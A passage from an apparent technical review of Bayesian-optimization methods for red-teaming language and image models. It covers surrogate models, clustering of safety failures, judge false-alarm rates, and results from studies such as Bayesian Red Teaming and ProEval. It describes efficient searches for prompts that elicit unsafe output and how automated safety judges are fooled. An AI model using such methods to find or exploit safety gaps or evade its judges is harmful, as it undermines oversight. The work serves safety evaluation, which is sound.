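The nearest-neighbor rules came close to XGBoost, within 18 hidden failures on Qwen and four on Gemma. This is the best evidence here for a distance-based kernel, since a Gaussian process with such a kernel also predicts mainly from nearby results. Logistic regression, which is closer to a linear kernel, did much worse on Qwen, although Broadwater and Broadwater did not tune it. So the linear models that performed so well as optimizers in the last section may not be the best choice for finding scattered failures.

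The evidence from Gemma is weaker. Testing the longest prompts first found 35 hidden failures, almost as many as ranking prompts by similarity to the five nearest early failures. Because there were only 40 hits, the 95% interval for the main lift is wide, from 1.34 to 2.36. The benchmark's own labels, a kind of named setting, helped on both models, but less than the embedding.

The judge is a bigger concern. One of the researchers scored 200 responses without seeing the judge's labels and agreed with 80% of them. About 19% of the responses the judge labeled as failures were acceptable to the researcher. Such errors matter more with 150 responses per prompt, because a single false alarm makes a safe prompt count as a hidden failure. If the judge wrongly flagged one safe response in 1,000, about 14% of prompts with no real failures would appear to fail at least once. If the judge also makes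 similar errors on similar prompts, part of the lift comes from the judge rather than the target model.

The design has other limits. Broadwater and Broadwater did not fit a Gaussian process, and they ranked the prompts once instead of updating the ranking after each result. They may have chosen their main set of features after seeing the results. Each ranking also relied on about 23,000 early responses, far more than someone testing expensive agents could afford. They repeated the experiment with Qwen on 313 prompts from another benchmark, StrongREJECT, but it had too few hidden failures to support a firm conclusion. Without a safety prompt, the top tenth of the ranking contained three of the 21 hidden failures.

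### Letting a language model choose the settings

A tester with 30 results instead of 23,000 needs a much simpler description. Lin and colleagues at Meta have a language model invent one during the search. Their method, ReElicit, looks for the system prompt that gives a target model the highest accuracy on a benchmark. This problem has the same form as a search for failures, since every candidate is a text and every test returns one number.

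1. Propose. A language model reads the task description and the system prompts tested so far, with their scores. It suggests several small sets of features that might explain the scores.
2. Place. The language model rates every prompt from 0 to 1 on each feature, without seeing the scores. ReElicit keeps the set of features that best predicts scores held out from the fit.
3. Choose. A Gaussian process fitted to these ratings selects five new points, using a version of expected improvement for noisy scores.
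4. Write. The language model writes a system prompt for each point and revises it to bring its ratings closer to the target. The target model then runs the new prompts, and the loop starts again.

The chosen sets usually had two or three features. For a task on detecting sarcasm, one run began with two features, how explicitly the prompt listed cues for sarcasm and how much it stressed the speaker's intent. Two rounds later, the run had replaced the second feature with how simply the prompt described the task, and the prediction error had fallen by two-thirds. The ratings were repeatable. When the language model rated the same prompts three times, fewer than 4% of the ratings had a standard deviation above 0.05.

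Lin and colleagues compared ReElicit with four methods in which a language model writes prompts without a surrogate. They used ten tasks, with 30 runs per task and 30 evaluations per run. ReElicit had the highest average accuracy on four tasks, tied for the highest on one, and was not significantly below the best method on the other five. It averaged 58.8% across all ten tasks, and the next best method averaged 57.3%.

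They also removed parts of the method to see what each contributed. When they replaced the points the Gaussian process selected with random points in the same feature space, accuracy fell by 0.7 percentage points. Skipping the revisions lowered accuracy by 0.9 points. Keeping the first set of features throughout lowered it by 0.3 points, which could be due to chance. The Gaussian process therefore helped, but only about as much as the revisions did.

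Lin and colleagues give three reasons for not using raw embeddings with so little data. They argue that a surrogate with thousands of dimensions learns almost nothing from a few observations. Compressing the embedding keeps the directions in which texts vary most, but these may be unrelated to the score. A point in the compressed space also still has to be converted into text. Their experiments don't test these arguments, because none of the competing methods fitted a Gaussian process to raw embeddings. Long length scales can also make high-dimensional surrogates useful, which weakens the first argument. But ReElicit fits its surrogate to between five and 25 scores, and no experiment described so far gains much from a raw embedding with so few.

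A theorem in the same paper shows what the method relies on. Suppose the features misplace every prompt by at most η compared with an ideal description. A prompt that is within δ of the best score, according to the best approximation that these features allow, is then truly within

δ + 2BLη

of the best. L measures how sensitive the kernel is to distance, and B measures how complicated the true score function is. If small changes to a prompt cause large jumps in the score, B is large and the guarantee is worth little. Accuracy averaged over 250 or 500 questions probably changes gradually as the system prompt changes. A single harmful request that either passes or fails may not.

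### The objection that failures are isolated points

Many people who have tried to break a language model would doubt that its failures form regions, because changing a few words in a refused request can be enough to make the model comply. If failures are isolated points, finding one doesn't help predict how the model will respond to similar prompts, and choosing tests with a Gaussian process can do no better than choosing them at random.

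In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) measured how often rewording a harmful request changes whether a model responds safely. They put 370 harmful requests to five models in their original wording and in four other versions, including a paraphrase and a Chinese translation. Depending on the model, 5% to 13% of the requests got a safe response in the original wording but an unsafe one in at least one other version. When they ran the original wording five times on two of the models at temperature zero, no response changed from safe to unsafe, so random variation doesn't explain the difference.

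Models are also inconsistent on harmless requests. Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025), in *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, built about 10,000 prompts from groups of paraphrases and found that some models accept one wording and refuse another. Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 8B each refused about 4.7% of the prompts. By a measure that compares each refused prompt with the most similar accepted ones, 41% of Mistral's refusals were severely inconsistent, compared with 0.4% of Qwen's. Models with the same refusal rate can therefore differ greatly in how abruptly the function changes between similar prompts.

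The reply is that failures can be sensitive to wording and still cluster, and the data from Zhou and colleagues support this too. GPT-4o-mini failed on 28 of the 370 requests in the original wording. In Chinese it failed on 26 of those 28, but on only 24 of the other 342. A request that failed in English therefore had a 93% chance of failing in Chinese, compared with 7% for one that passed. The correlation between the two results is about 0.66, so under a Gaussian process, testing one wording would remove about 44% of the variance for the other. Across all five wordings, 17% of requests failed at least once on this model. If the wordings had failed independently at the same rates, it would have been 37%. (Three of the four new wordings came from the same Chinese translation software, which may make them more alike than rewordings in general.)

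But this only shows that versions of one request fail together, and a developer has little use for a method that finds more versions of a known failure. The test by Broadwater and Broadwater is more relevant because it involved predicting failures on intents missing from the training data. Its lifts of 2.54 and 1.87 suggest that clusters extend beyond single requests, though they are quite loose.

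Claims about larger regions need more caution. *Manifold of Failure* (Munshi, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) mapped failures by how indirectly a prompt asks and how much authority the user claims, using a grid of 625 cells and 15,000 queries per model. On Llama-3-8B, 370 of the 394 filled cells contained a failure, which looks like one huge region. GPT-OSS-20B had failures in 146 of 227 filled cells, with safe cells scattered among them, and GPT-5-Mini had no failures.

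However, a map of worst cases can look smooth even when the failures are isolated points, because each cell records only the worst prompt found there. The 15,000 queries on Llama-3-8B average about 38 per filled cell. If every prompt had an independent 5% chance of failing, whatever its settings, and the queries were evenly spread, about 86% of those cells would contain a failure.

### What evidence would decide it

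The two views disagree about where the variation in scores comes from. A score can be split into

overall average + topic or tactic + request + wording + run

where each later term is the deviation that remains after the earlier ones. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates the variance between questions from the variance between repeated answers to the same question. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) adds a term for wording, and requires that the different wordings keep the task, the answer format and the scoring the same. Adding topics or tactics would complete the design. A tester might take 40 topics, five requests per topic, four wordings per request and five runs of each, which makes 4,000 runs. That costs $40 at a cent per run, or $40,000 at $10.

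After run-to-run noise is removed, if most of the remaining variance is between wordings of the same request, a failure is little help in predicting other results. If most of it is between requests, a surrogate can predict results for rewordings but will not lead the tester to new problems. A failure can help the tester find a different problem only if there is variance between topics or tactics. If 1% of runs fail, 4,000 runs give about 40 failures, which is too few to separate these sources of variance well, so the design needs graded scores or a pool with a higher failure rate.

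The tester can check this with a variogram, a simple plot that geologists use. For every pair of tested prompts, the tester takes half the squared difference between their scores, then plots the average against the distance between the prompts. If the curve is already at its full height for the closest pairs, the description contains no useful information about failures. If the curve starts low and rises gradually, the distance at which it levels off shows how far apart two prompts can be before one's result stops helping to predict the other's. The tester can draw this curve for each of the five descriptions and use the one with the clearest rise.

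The most convincing evidence would be a search that holds out whole topics and finds more failures than both random testing and a nearest-neighbor rule. It should include prompts optimized by an algorithm against the target model, since those are the most likely to be isolated points. Neither Broadwater and Broadwater nor Zhou and colleagues tested such prompts.

### Turning a chosen point back into text

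With a fixed pool, every candidate point already has a prompt attached. If the acquisition function searches the whole embedding space, it returns a list of numbers that the tester must turn into a prompt. An ordinary embedding model can't do this because it only converts text to numbers, and most lists of numbers are not the embedding of any sensible text. The tester could run the nearest prompt in the pool, but with hundreds of dimensions even that prompt may be too far away for the predicted score to apply.

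One solution is to search a space that a language model can already turn into text. Li (2025), in *DRO-InstructZero*, describes how an earlier system, InstructZero, does this. The surrogate works with a short list of numbers, ten in Li's experiments. A fixed random matrix expands the list into the format that an open-source language model uses for its input words, and the model then writes an instruction from that input and a few examples of the task. InstructZero gives the instruction's score to the ten numbers that produced it, so it never has to reverse an embedding. But distant points can lead to nearly the same instruction. Its kernel therefore mixes two similarities:

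k = λ × (similarity of the points) + (1 − λ) × (similarity of the instructions)

ReElicit avoids the problem differently, because its target is a description that a language model can read, such as a high rating for listing cues and a low one for simplicity. The language model's first attempt still rarely matches the target, so ReElicit rates the text, tells the language model which features are furthest off, and asks for a revision. Prompts that ended up closer to their target were more likely to improve on the best score so far. Whatever the method, the surrogate should record each result at the position of the text that the target model actually received, because the prompt at the intended position was never run.

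Huang and colleagues don't use a target point, because their generator works from the prompts with the highest acquisition function values. This is easier, but it gives the tester less control over where the new prompt lands.

Red teaming adds a difficulty that did not arise in ReElicit, where the system prompts were harmless. Zhou and colleagues point out that safety-trained models tend to refuse or distort harmful requests when asked to reword them. A generator that does this will produce prompts in the harmless parts of the space and leave gaps where the surrogate predicts the worst failures.

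## How can a long and variable response be reduced to a score?

A target model can return several pages of text, an image or a log of an agent's actions, and it may respond differently when the same test is run again. A standard Gaussian process uses only the judge's score of the response, so it can't learn from anything the score leaves out.

### What a single score leaves out

StrongREJECT, a benchmark mentioned in the last section, has a scoring formula that shows what can go missing. The judge records whether the target model refused (r is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise) and rates how convincing and how specific the response is (c and s, each from 1 to 5). The score, which Broadwater and Broadwater used as a second measure of failure, is

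S = (1 − r)(c + s − 2) / 8

A response scores 0.5 if it is convincing but vague (c = 5, s = 1), detailed but implausible, or middling on both counts. Every refusal scores 0, even one that then gives part of the answer.

A single score loses more information when it covers several harms. Suppose an image generator's score is the worst of ten ratings, for violence, likenesses of real people and so on. Two prompts can both score 0.9 for unrelated reasons, yet the surrogate must fit both with one kernel and one length scale. It also can't predict which harm to expect, and the diminishing-returns rule for collecting diverse failures depends on that prediction.

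The ratings may also differ in reliability. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that language models were generally poor at spotting unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance, and better at recognizing explicit violence. A combined score treats both kinds of rating as equally reliable.

### Separate or correlated surrogates

The simplest alternative is to fit one surrogate per harm, each with its own length scale and noise variance. Maddox, Balandat and colleagues (2021) point out in *Bayesian Optimization with High-Dimensional Outputs* that this ignores correlations between the outputs, and that many separate models take a lot of memory and time.

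A multi-output Gaussian process models all the outputs together. In its most popular form, the covariance between harm i at prompt x and harm j at prompt x′ is

k([x, i], [x′, j]) = k_D(x, x′) × k_T(i, j)

where k_D is an ordinary kernel for prompts and k_T is a table of covariances between harms. Take prompts A and C from the worked example, which have a correlation of 0.8, and suppose two harms have a correlation of 0.5. A scored 0.9 for one harm, and nobody has rated it for the other. The covariance between A's known score and C's score for the unrated harm is 0.09 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.036. That is enough to raise the prediction for C from 0.20 to 0.45.

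The correlations help less when the judge rates every harm on every test. Without noise, the k_T terms cancel out of the formula for the mean, so the mean predictions match those from separate surrogates. But the correlations still matter when the tester combines the harms. When each of ten harms has a 5% chance of occurring, the chance of at least one is 40% if they are independent and 5% if they always occur together.

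The table gives the approximate number of operations needed to fit each model to n tests with m outputs.

| Model | Operations | With 300 tests and 10 harms |
|---|---|---|
| One surrogate for a combined score | n³ | 27 million |
| One surrogate per harm | mn³ | 270 million |
| Correlated outputs, general method | m³n³ | 27 billion |
| Correlated outputs, every harm rated on every test | n³ + m³ + nm(n + m) | 28 million |

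The shortcut in the last row relies on the regular structure that the covariance matrix has when no ratings are missing and the noise variance is constant. Maddox and colleagues found a similar shortcut for drawing random functions from the posterior, which reduces the main term in the computing time from n³m³ to n³ + m³. They used it with as many as 65,000 outputs when tuning an optical instrument.

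### Combining predictions with a known formula

A composite model predicts several features of the response and then combines them. Astudillo and Frazier (2019), in *Bayesian Optimization of Composite Functions*, write the score as f(x) = g(h(x)), where h is the list of unknown features and g is a known formula that takes almost no time to compute. Expected improvement becomes

EI(x) = E[max(g(h(x)) − b, 0)]

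where b is the best score so far. For most formulas g there is no exact solution. The tester draws many possible values of h(x) from the posterior, applies g to each, and averages the amounts by which the results exceed b. Once the model is fitted, predicting the features of one candidate takes on the order of mn² operations if the outputs are independent and m²n² if they are correlated.

With the StrongREJECT formula as g, the features are r, c and s. Suppose one prompt gets a refusal half the time and a fully convincing, specific answer the other half, while another always gets a middling answer. Both average 0.5, but only the first can beat a best score so far of 0.9. A composite model can represent that difference, whereas a normal distribution fitted to the scores cannot put half its probability at 0 and half at 1. For an agent, h could include the number of files it deleted, the money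 it spent and whether it asked for permission. If the developer later decides that deleting files is worse than overspending, the tester can change g without rerunning any tests.

Astudillo and Frazier tested the method on two artificial problems with three or four inputs and four or five outputs. It matched the best standard method's 100-test result after about 10 tests on one problem and 30 on the other. On one problem, even randomly chosen tests did surprisingly well with the composite model, so much of the gain there came from keeping the extra information. These results assume noise-free scores and fewer than 20 inputs, neither of which is typical of red teaming.

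In principle, h could be the embedding of the whole response. But no known formula turns an embedding into a severity, so g would itself be a trained model with its own errors.

### When to repeat a prompt

If a prompt fails with probability p on each independent run, it passes N runs in a row with probability (1 − p)^N. A prompt that fails 2% of the time passes five runs in a row with probability 0.98⁵ ≈ 0.90, but fails at least once in 150 runs with probability 1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰ ≈ 0.95. The AIR-Bench experiment found hundreds of hidden failures by repeating prompts in this way. Whether repeating a prompt is more useful than trying a new one depends on the tester's goal.

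For an average failure rate, new prompts are usually better. *Beyond the Singular* (2025) gives the variance of the estimate from n prompts with k runs each:

[μ(1 − μ) − τ²] / (nk) + τ² / n

Here μ is the average failure rate and τ² is the variance of the failure probability between prompts. Extra runs per prompt shrink only the first term. With 1,000 runs, a 5% failure rate and τ² = 0.01, running 1,000 prompts once gives a standard error of 0.7 percentage points, while running 100 prompts ten times gives 1.2. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) likewise concludes that one response per prompt is best if new prompts cost nothing extra. If a new prompt costs as much to write as C runs, minimizing the variance for a fixed budget gives

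k = √(C × [μ(1 − μ) − τ²] / τ²)

In this example, a prompt that costs ten runs to write deserves about six runs.

A tester hunting for failures should usually move on to an untested prompt as well. Suppose the surrogate predicts a failure probability of q for a prompt, and that this prediction, treated as a beta prior, carries as much weight as two runs. After k passes, the predicted probability falls to 2q/(2 + k), which is 2q/7 after five. Another run of that prompt is then more likely to fail than a run of an untested prompt only if q was more than 3.5 times the untested prompt's predicted probability.

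Repeats make more sense when the goal is to learn the scores across the pool. Testing x reduces the variance at each prompt z by

c(x, z)² / (σ²(x) + r(x))

where c is the current posterior covariance, σ² is the posterior variance and r is the noise variance. The gain from a test is the sum of these reductions over the pool. Let G be the gain from the best available repeat. Rearranging a result that Binois, Huang and colleagues (2017), in *Replication or exploration?*, proved, repeating is best if every untested prompt x satisfies

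r(x) ≥ Σ c(x, z)² / G − σ²(x)

with the sum taken over all prompts z in the pool. In a simple case this reduces to a rule of thumb. Suppose the tester has run prompt A once, A is one of w nearly identical prompts, and the alternative is a new prompt unrelated to anything else. If both have prior variance v and noise variance r, the gain is v²/(v + r) for the new prompt and wv²r/[(v + r)(2v + r)] for the repeat. The repeat is better when

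w > 1 + 2v/r

With v = 0.09 and r = 0.01, A has to represent more than 19 prompts. With r = 0.25, the noise variance of a pass/fail result on a prompt that fails half the time, two prompts are enough. Running one of A's near-copies would provide about as much information as repeating A, but repeats are easier to compute with. Binois and colleagues show that averaging *a* repeats of one prompt and dividing its noise variance by *a* gives exactly the same predictions as entering every run separately. With five runs per prompt, the matrix calculation then takes 1/125 as much work.

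### Noise that varies between prompts

The standard Gaussian process assumes the same noise variance for every prompt. As a result, it gives too much weight to a single score when the target model refuses the prompt only half the time, and too little when the target model refuses consistently.

A few results from one prompt can give a misleading estimate of its noise variance. If a prompt fails 2% of the time, for example, five runs can all pass, which gives a variance of zero. Binois and colleagues fit a second Gaussian process to the logarithm of the noise variance, so that results from similar prompts contribute to the estimate. Their experiments suggest that assuming constant noise when choosing tests can lead to worse predictions. For systems with random outcomes, Moss and colleagues also suggest drawing the next test at random, favoring highly rated candidates, instead of always taking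 the top one.

Some of the noise comes from the judge. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026) notes that a language model can give the same response different scores, and treats the number of judgments per response as a quantity to optimize. It puts the cost of a human judgment at $5 and a model's at one cent or less. When an agent run costs $10, having a model grade it several times adds little to the total. But averaging the scores only reduces random disagreement, so a mistake that the judge makes every time will remain.

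### Most flagged responses can be false alarms

A judge's sensitivity is the share of real failures that it flags, and its specificity is the share of acceptable responses that it passes. Suppose 1% of 10,000 responses are failures, and the judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. It flags 90 of the 100 failures and 495 of the 9,900 acceptable responses, so only 90 of 585 flags, about 15%, are right. *Agentic Security* (2026) gives the general formula:

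share of flags that are right = πη / [πη + (1 − π)φ]

where π is the failure rate, η is the sensitivity and φ is the false-alarm rate, which is one minus the specificity. The paper describes a test in which most of the reported successes were refusals that quoted the harmful phrase. It estimates that the pattern-matching scorers supplied with most red-teaming tools catch about 90% of failures but also flag about 30% of benign responses. At a failure rate of 1%, only 3% of their flags would be right.

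A search can make this much worse, because a judge's mistakes cluster just as failures do. Suppose 200 prompts in a pool of 10,000 lead to safe refusals that the judge always flags as failures. Another 100 prompts produce real failures half the time, of which the judge catches 90%, and no other prompt gets a flag. The surrogate will learn to predict a flag rate of 100% for the first group and 45% for the second. Once it has found both groups, a greedy search with a budget of 200 tests will use nearly all of them on the refusals. Its lift, measured by flags, will be about 40, yet it will find hardly any real failures, while 200 random tests would find one on average.

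*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found signs of this in practice. It compared four judges with 6,642 human labels, using responses from four open-weight models under five attack methods. One method tries up to 10,000 variants of each request, which gives the judge many chances to make a mistake. In the paper's main example, this method had the highest success rate according to the judge but the lowest after correction for false alarms. Human ratings of harm also did not rise consistently as the attacks optimized their prompts.

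On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, the judges were close to guessing. With responses from Llama-3.1-8B, one judge ranked a harmful response above a harmless one between 48% and 64% of the time, depending on the attack. These figures cover only responses that another automatic judge had already flagged, because people labeled no others. That leaves out obvious refusals, which are easy to judge, but the responses a search returns are flagged ones too. The paper's counts imply that 22% of the flagged responses were really harmful, but the printed percentage is 78%.

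### How reliable are the judges?

Other studies report better agreement between judges and people. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) checked a judge on attempts to get frontier models to help with weapons and hacking. *Defense-as-Skill* (2026) and *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) checked judges of agent runs, and *SARSteer* (2025) checked a judge of models that accept audio.

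| Study | Sample | Agreement | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timm and colleagues | 600 attempts | 89% | missed 24% of failures, false-alarm rate under 5% for every model |
| *Defense-as-Skill* | equal numbers of flagged and unflagged runs | 98% | all false alarms |
| *ForesightSafety-SAGE* | 160 runs, two people each | 78% | the two people agreed on 80% |
| *SARSteer* | 500 responses | 91% | 43 false alarms, 3 missed failures |

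When failures are rare, a judge with high agreement can still be wrong about most of the responses it flags. The *SARSteer* judge caught 98% of failures and correctly passed 86% of safe responses. If those rates held in a pool where 1% of responses were failures, about 7% of the responses it flagged would be failures. All 43 of its false alarms were refusals followed by harmless discussion of the same topic, a systematic mistake that a search can exploit.

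The judge that Timm and colleagues used erred in the other direction, missing 33% of failures in biology and 11% in hacking. The judge that Broadwater and Broadwater used, whose false alarms were described in the last section, also missed 24% of real failures. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a judge of agents that handle transactions caught only about a fifth of the kinds of failure that people had identified. The paper concludes that a flag rate near zero from such a judge is almost no evidence of the true failure rate.

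Some disagreement comes from different definitions of failure. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) applied eight automatic judges to the same 1,040 responses from two Llama models. One of the researchers labeled 4.2% of the Llama-2 responses and 5.0% of the Llama-3 responses as failures. The judges labeled between 1.9% and 7.7% of a model's responses as failures, with both extremes for Llama-3. The judge with the lowest rate missed 16 of the 26 Llama-3 responses that the researcher had labeled as failures, mostly misinformation. The judge with the highest rate flagged 34 acceptable responses, 32 of them refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or other weapons. A study could report either model as the safer one, depending on which of these two judges it used.

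Wan and colleagues separate two questions that judges tend to mix up: whether the target model did what the request asked, and whether the result could cause harm. An absurd fake news story may satisfy a request but be unable to fool anyone. Of the 76 red-teaming papers they reviewed, 23 gave no definition of harm and only five developed their own. A tester needs to define harm before fitting a surrogate, because changing the definition changes f.

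### Checking and correcting the scores

Graded scores distinguish a near miss from a flat refusal, so the surrogate can learn from them before the first failure. This works only if the judge uses the whole scale. In the comparison by Wan and colleagues, one judge's scores from 0 to 10 clustered at the two ends, so they were little more informative than a pass or a fail. With another judge, which scored from 1 to 5, the failure rate was 4.6% if scores of 3 or more counted as failures and 1.3% if only a 5 did. The tester should choose the threshold before looking at the results.

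People also need to check samples of both flagged and unflagged responses. The flagged sample shows how many flags are false alarms, but failures the judge missed can only be found in the unflagged sample. In the example with 10,000 responses, the 9,415 unflagged ones contain ten failures. A tester would have to check about 940 of them, on average, to find one failure, which would cost roughly $4,700 at $5 per check.

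Disagreement between cheap judges can help narrow down which responses to check by hand. In the study by Wan and colleagues, all eight judges agreed on 928 of the 1,040 responses. Checking the other 112 by hand, plus the ten that every judge flagged, would have found at least 45 of the 48 failures. However, *A Coin Flip for Safety* found types of request on which judges agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong, so some unanimous verdicts need checking too.

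The checks can also correct a failure rate. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the standard formula, known as the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

corrected rate = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, the flag rate is 5.85% and the corrected rate is 0.0085/0.85 = 1%. But the result depends heavily on the estimated specificity. If the tester estimates it at 96% instead of 95%, the corrected rate is 2.2%, and at 94% it is negative. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) cites earlier work showing that the corrected rate can have a larger average error than the uncorrected one. The formula also assumes that the judge's error rates are the same in the checked sample as in the tests. A search breaks this assumption when it moves toward prompts that fool the judge, so the tester has to keep checking new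 samples during the search.

### Combining cheap and expensive judges

A surrogate can use both kinds of judgment at once. *A Fused Gaussian Process Bandit Framework for Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization* (2026) describes the general strategy, in which many cheap results establish the overall trend and a few expensive ones correct local bias. A common form is

expensive score(x) = ρ × cheap score(x) + δ(x)

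where ρ is a constant and δ is a second Gaussian process for the cheap judge's bias. If the two processes are independent, the variance of the expensive score is ρ² times the variance of the cheap score plus the variance of δ. Cheap judgments shrink only the first part, so beyond some point another thousand of them are worth less than one human check.

Suppose the cheap judge scores a refusal 1 and a person scores it 0. With ρ = 1, a prior standard deviation of 0.5 for δ and a noise variance of 0.01, the estimated bias for a second prompt that has a correlation of 0.8 with the first is 0.8 × (0.25/0.26) × (−1) ≈ −0.77. If the cheap judge also gives the second prompt a 1, its predicted human score is about 0.23. One human check can therefore steer the search away from a cluster of false alarms, if the judge makes similar mistakes on similar prompts.

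The combined model can fail if the relationship between the judges is too complicated for it. *Rethinking Bayesian Optimization for Co-Optimizing LLM Training Configurations* (2026) found that methods of this type did worse than one in which a separate neural network used results from partly trained models to predict results that require more compute. That setting differs from combining judges' scores, and a tester with 50 human labels may not have enough examples to train a neural network.

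A red teamer also has to decide when to use the expensive judge. *Beyond Static Bias* (2026) tested a rule that accounts for the way the cheap judge's mismatch shrinks with use. The rule did better than both a method that assumes a fixed mismatch and expensive checks alone. But the experiment gave the rule a known limit on the mismatch. A red teamer has to estimate that limit from human checks, and it may change as the search reaches new kinds of response.

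## How many failures has it found in language and image models?

*Query-Efficient Black-Box Red Teaming via Bayesian Optimization* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2023) is an early demonstration of the whole loop on generative models. Its method, Bayesian Red Teaming, searched pools of up to a million inputs for ones that drew offensive output from chatbots, a text-completion model and an image generator. On one pool, 10.3% of the tests it chose failed, compared with 0.8% of random tests. However, the target models are now obsolete, and the method used budgets of 5,000 to 20,000 tests. At $10 per agent run, 20,000 tests would cost $200,000.

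### How Bayesian Red Teaming works

Each search began with 50 random tests. The surrogate was a Gaussian process that took a general sentence embedding as input and used a Matérn kernel with a separate length scale for each embedding dimension. To limit computation, Lee and colleagues fitted it to at most 1,000 past results, picked to be as different from each other as possible. The judge was a classifier that scored each response from −1 to 1, and any score above 0 counted as a failure.

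The acquisition function was expected improvement with a diversity penalty. It rated each candidate by how far it should raise the value of

score − λ × (similarity to the failures found so far)

above the best value so far. Ordinary expected improvement would look for ever worse failures. To avoid this, Lee and colleagues treated every past failure as a score of 0 when they calculated the value to beat, so a new input could earn a high rating without being worse than the worst failure. The weight λ adjusted itself during the search. It rose by 1% when the failures became more alike than a preset limit, and fell by about 1% when they were comfortably within it. Tests ran in batches of ten, drawn from the 200 highest-rated candidates with a determinantal rule that favors varied batches.

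A search with 20,000 tests took three hours on one graphics card, or about half a second per test.

### Results on chatbots

The table shows the share of 20,000 tests that failed on the chatbot BlenderBot-3B. The "cheap ranking" method tests the inputs that a classifier rates most offensive, without learning from any test results. The combined method is Bayesian Red Teaming with the classifier's rating added to the embedding as one more number. The last column shows the failure rate of a perfect search, which is limited by how many failures the pool contains. It is calculated from the pool size and the random failure rate.

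| Pool | Inputs | Random | Basic method | Cheap ranking | Combined | Perfect search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions written by the model Bloom | 1 million | 0.8% | 10.3% | 7.8% | 12.4% | 40% |
| Questions written by the model OPT-66B | 500,000 | 4.2% | 11.4% | 41.5% | 52.5% | 100% |
| ConvAI2 (small talk) | 116,000 | 1.1% | 4.3% | 4.8% | 4.8% | 6% |
| Empathetic Dialogues | 63,000 | 2.8% | 7.0% | 6.5% | 7.2% | 9% |
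| Bot Adversarial Dialogue | 63,000 | 25.2% | 50.2% | 57.2% | 57.5% | 79% |

The basic method beat random testing on every pool, with a lift between 2 and 13. The simple ranking was harder to beat. Learning from the results helped a lot on the Bloom questions, where the combined method found about 2,480 failures and the simple ranking about 1,560, but it added almost nothing on the three dialogue pools.

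The difference was small partly because the budget was so large relative to those pools. With 20,000 tests on 63,000 inputs, a tester runs almost a third of the pool, and lift can't exceed about 3. The ranking alone found roughly three-quarters of all the failures in each dialogue pool. The difference was larger with a smaller budget and a more robust chatbot. When Lee and colleagues ran 5,000 tests from Bot Adversarial Dialogue on "Friend chat", a chatbot based on GPT-3.5, the ranking alone found failures in 40.8% of tests and the combined method in 52.5%.

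On the OPT-66B questions, the basic method did far worse than the simple ranking, so a tester with access to the classifier would have done better without the Gaussian process. The cause isn't clear. The same method reached 40.8% with the same pool on another chatbot, GODEL-large. The diversity penalty probably wasn't the cause, since the failures on BlenderBot were already more varied than the limit required.

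Ranking prompts by how toxic they look can also do worse than choosing at random. For GPT-3, Lee and colleagues used a dataset of prompts with stored completions, so they ran no new tests on the model. Among 10,000 selected prompts, 34.1% had toxic completions when chosen at random, but only 24.0% did when chosen for looking most toxic. The basic method reached 50.6% and the combined method 59.1%. Unlike a fixed ranking, a surrogate is updated with the results, so it can correct for a plausible rule that turns out to be wrong.

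### Were these real failures?

The chatbot judge scored the user's message together with the reply, so an offensive message could raise the score of a harmless reply. This would inflate the results of any method that picks offensive inputs. Lee and colleagues partly addressed this by removing the inputs that the classifier rated as offensive and searching the rest. On the filtered Bloom questions, 0.6% of random tests failed, compared with 3.1% for the ranking method and 6.4% for the combined method. On filtered ConvAI2, the ranking method and the combined method tied again, at 3.4%.

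They also paid people to check some results, but only for a version of the method that alters the inputs it selects. In a random sample of 500 of its tests on ConvAI2, the classifier flagged 224 failures, and human raters confirmed 131 of them (58.5%). The raters also found 55 failures that the classifier had missed, for a total of 186. The total was 48 for each of two rival methods in which a language model wrote new inputs, so the method still had an advantage when people judged the results.

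For images, Lee and colleagues tested Stable Diffusion 1.4 with a pool of about 79,000 image descriptions. In 5,000 tests, 27.6% of the selected descriptions failed, compared with 5.5% of those chosen at random, a lift of 5. The judge was the sexual-content filter released with the model. This experiment is weaker evidence than the chatbot results because they did not report a human check or a comparison with a ranking that takes little compute.

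### ProEval's search with 100 tests

A budget of 100 tests is much closer to what a tester of expensive systems could afford. Huang and colleagues used this budget in ProEval's search for failures, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the target model. The tests were reasoning questions, not adversarial safety prompts, and a failure was simply a wrong answer. StrategyQA asks yes/no questions that require several facts, and GSM8K consists of grade-school math problems. (Huang and colleagues did use safety datasets, but only to estimate average performance.)

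They tried three ways of using the surrogate. In the first, it selects questions from the benchmark using the level-set rule, which picks uncertain inputs among the likely failures. In the second, it selects examples to show a generator, Gemini 3 Pro, which then writes a new question. The third, topic-guided version is the same as the second, except that the generator must also write about a topic chosen by the slot-machine rule described earlier. The table gives failure rates for the versions that use a raw text embedding.

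| How the 100 questions were chosen | StrategyQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| From the benchmark, at random | 17.3% | 7.0% |
| From the benchmark, by the surrogate | 48.0% | 30.0% |
| Generated without guidance | 30.3% | 7.3% |
| Generated with random topics | 20.0% | 5.3% |
| Generated from random examples | 22.3% | 6.3% |
| Generated from the surrogate's examples | 40.3% | 27.7% |
| Generated from the surrogate's examples, with guided topics | 26.0% | 31.3% |

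Selecting from the benchmark gave a lift of 2.8 on StrategyQA and 4.3 on GSM8K. On the selected StrategyQA questions, which have yes/no answers, the target model did about as well as random guessing. Tuning the embedding on past evaluations had improved most estimates of average performance, but it did not help here, giving failure rates of 46% and 28%.

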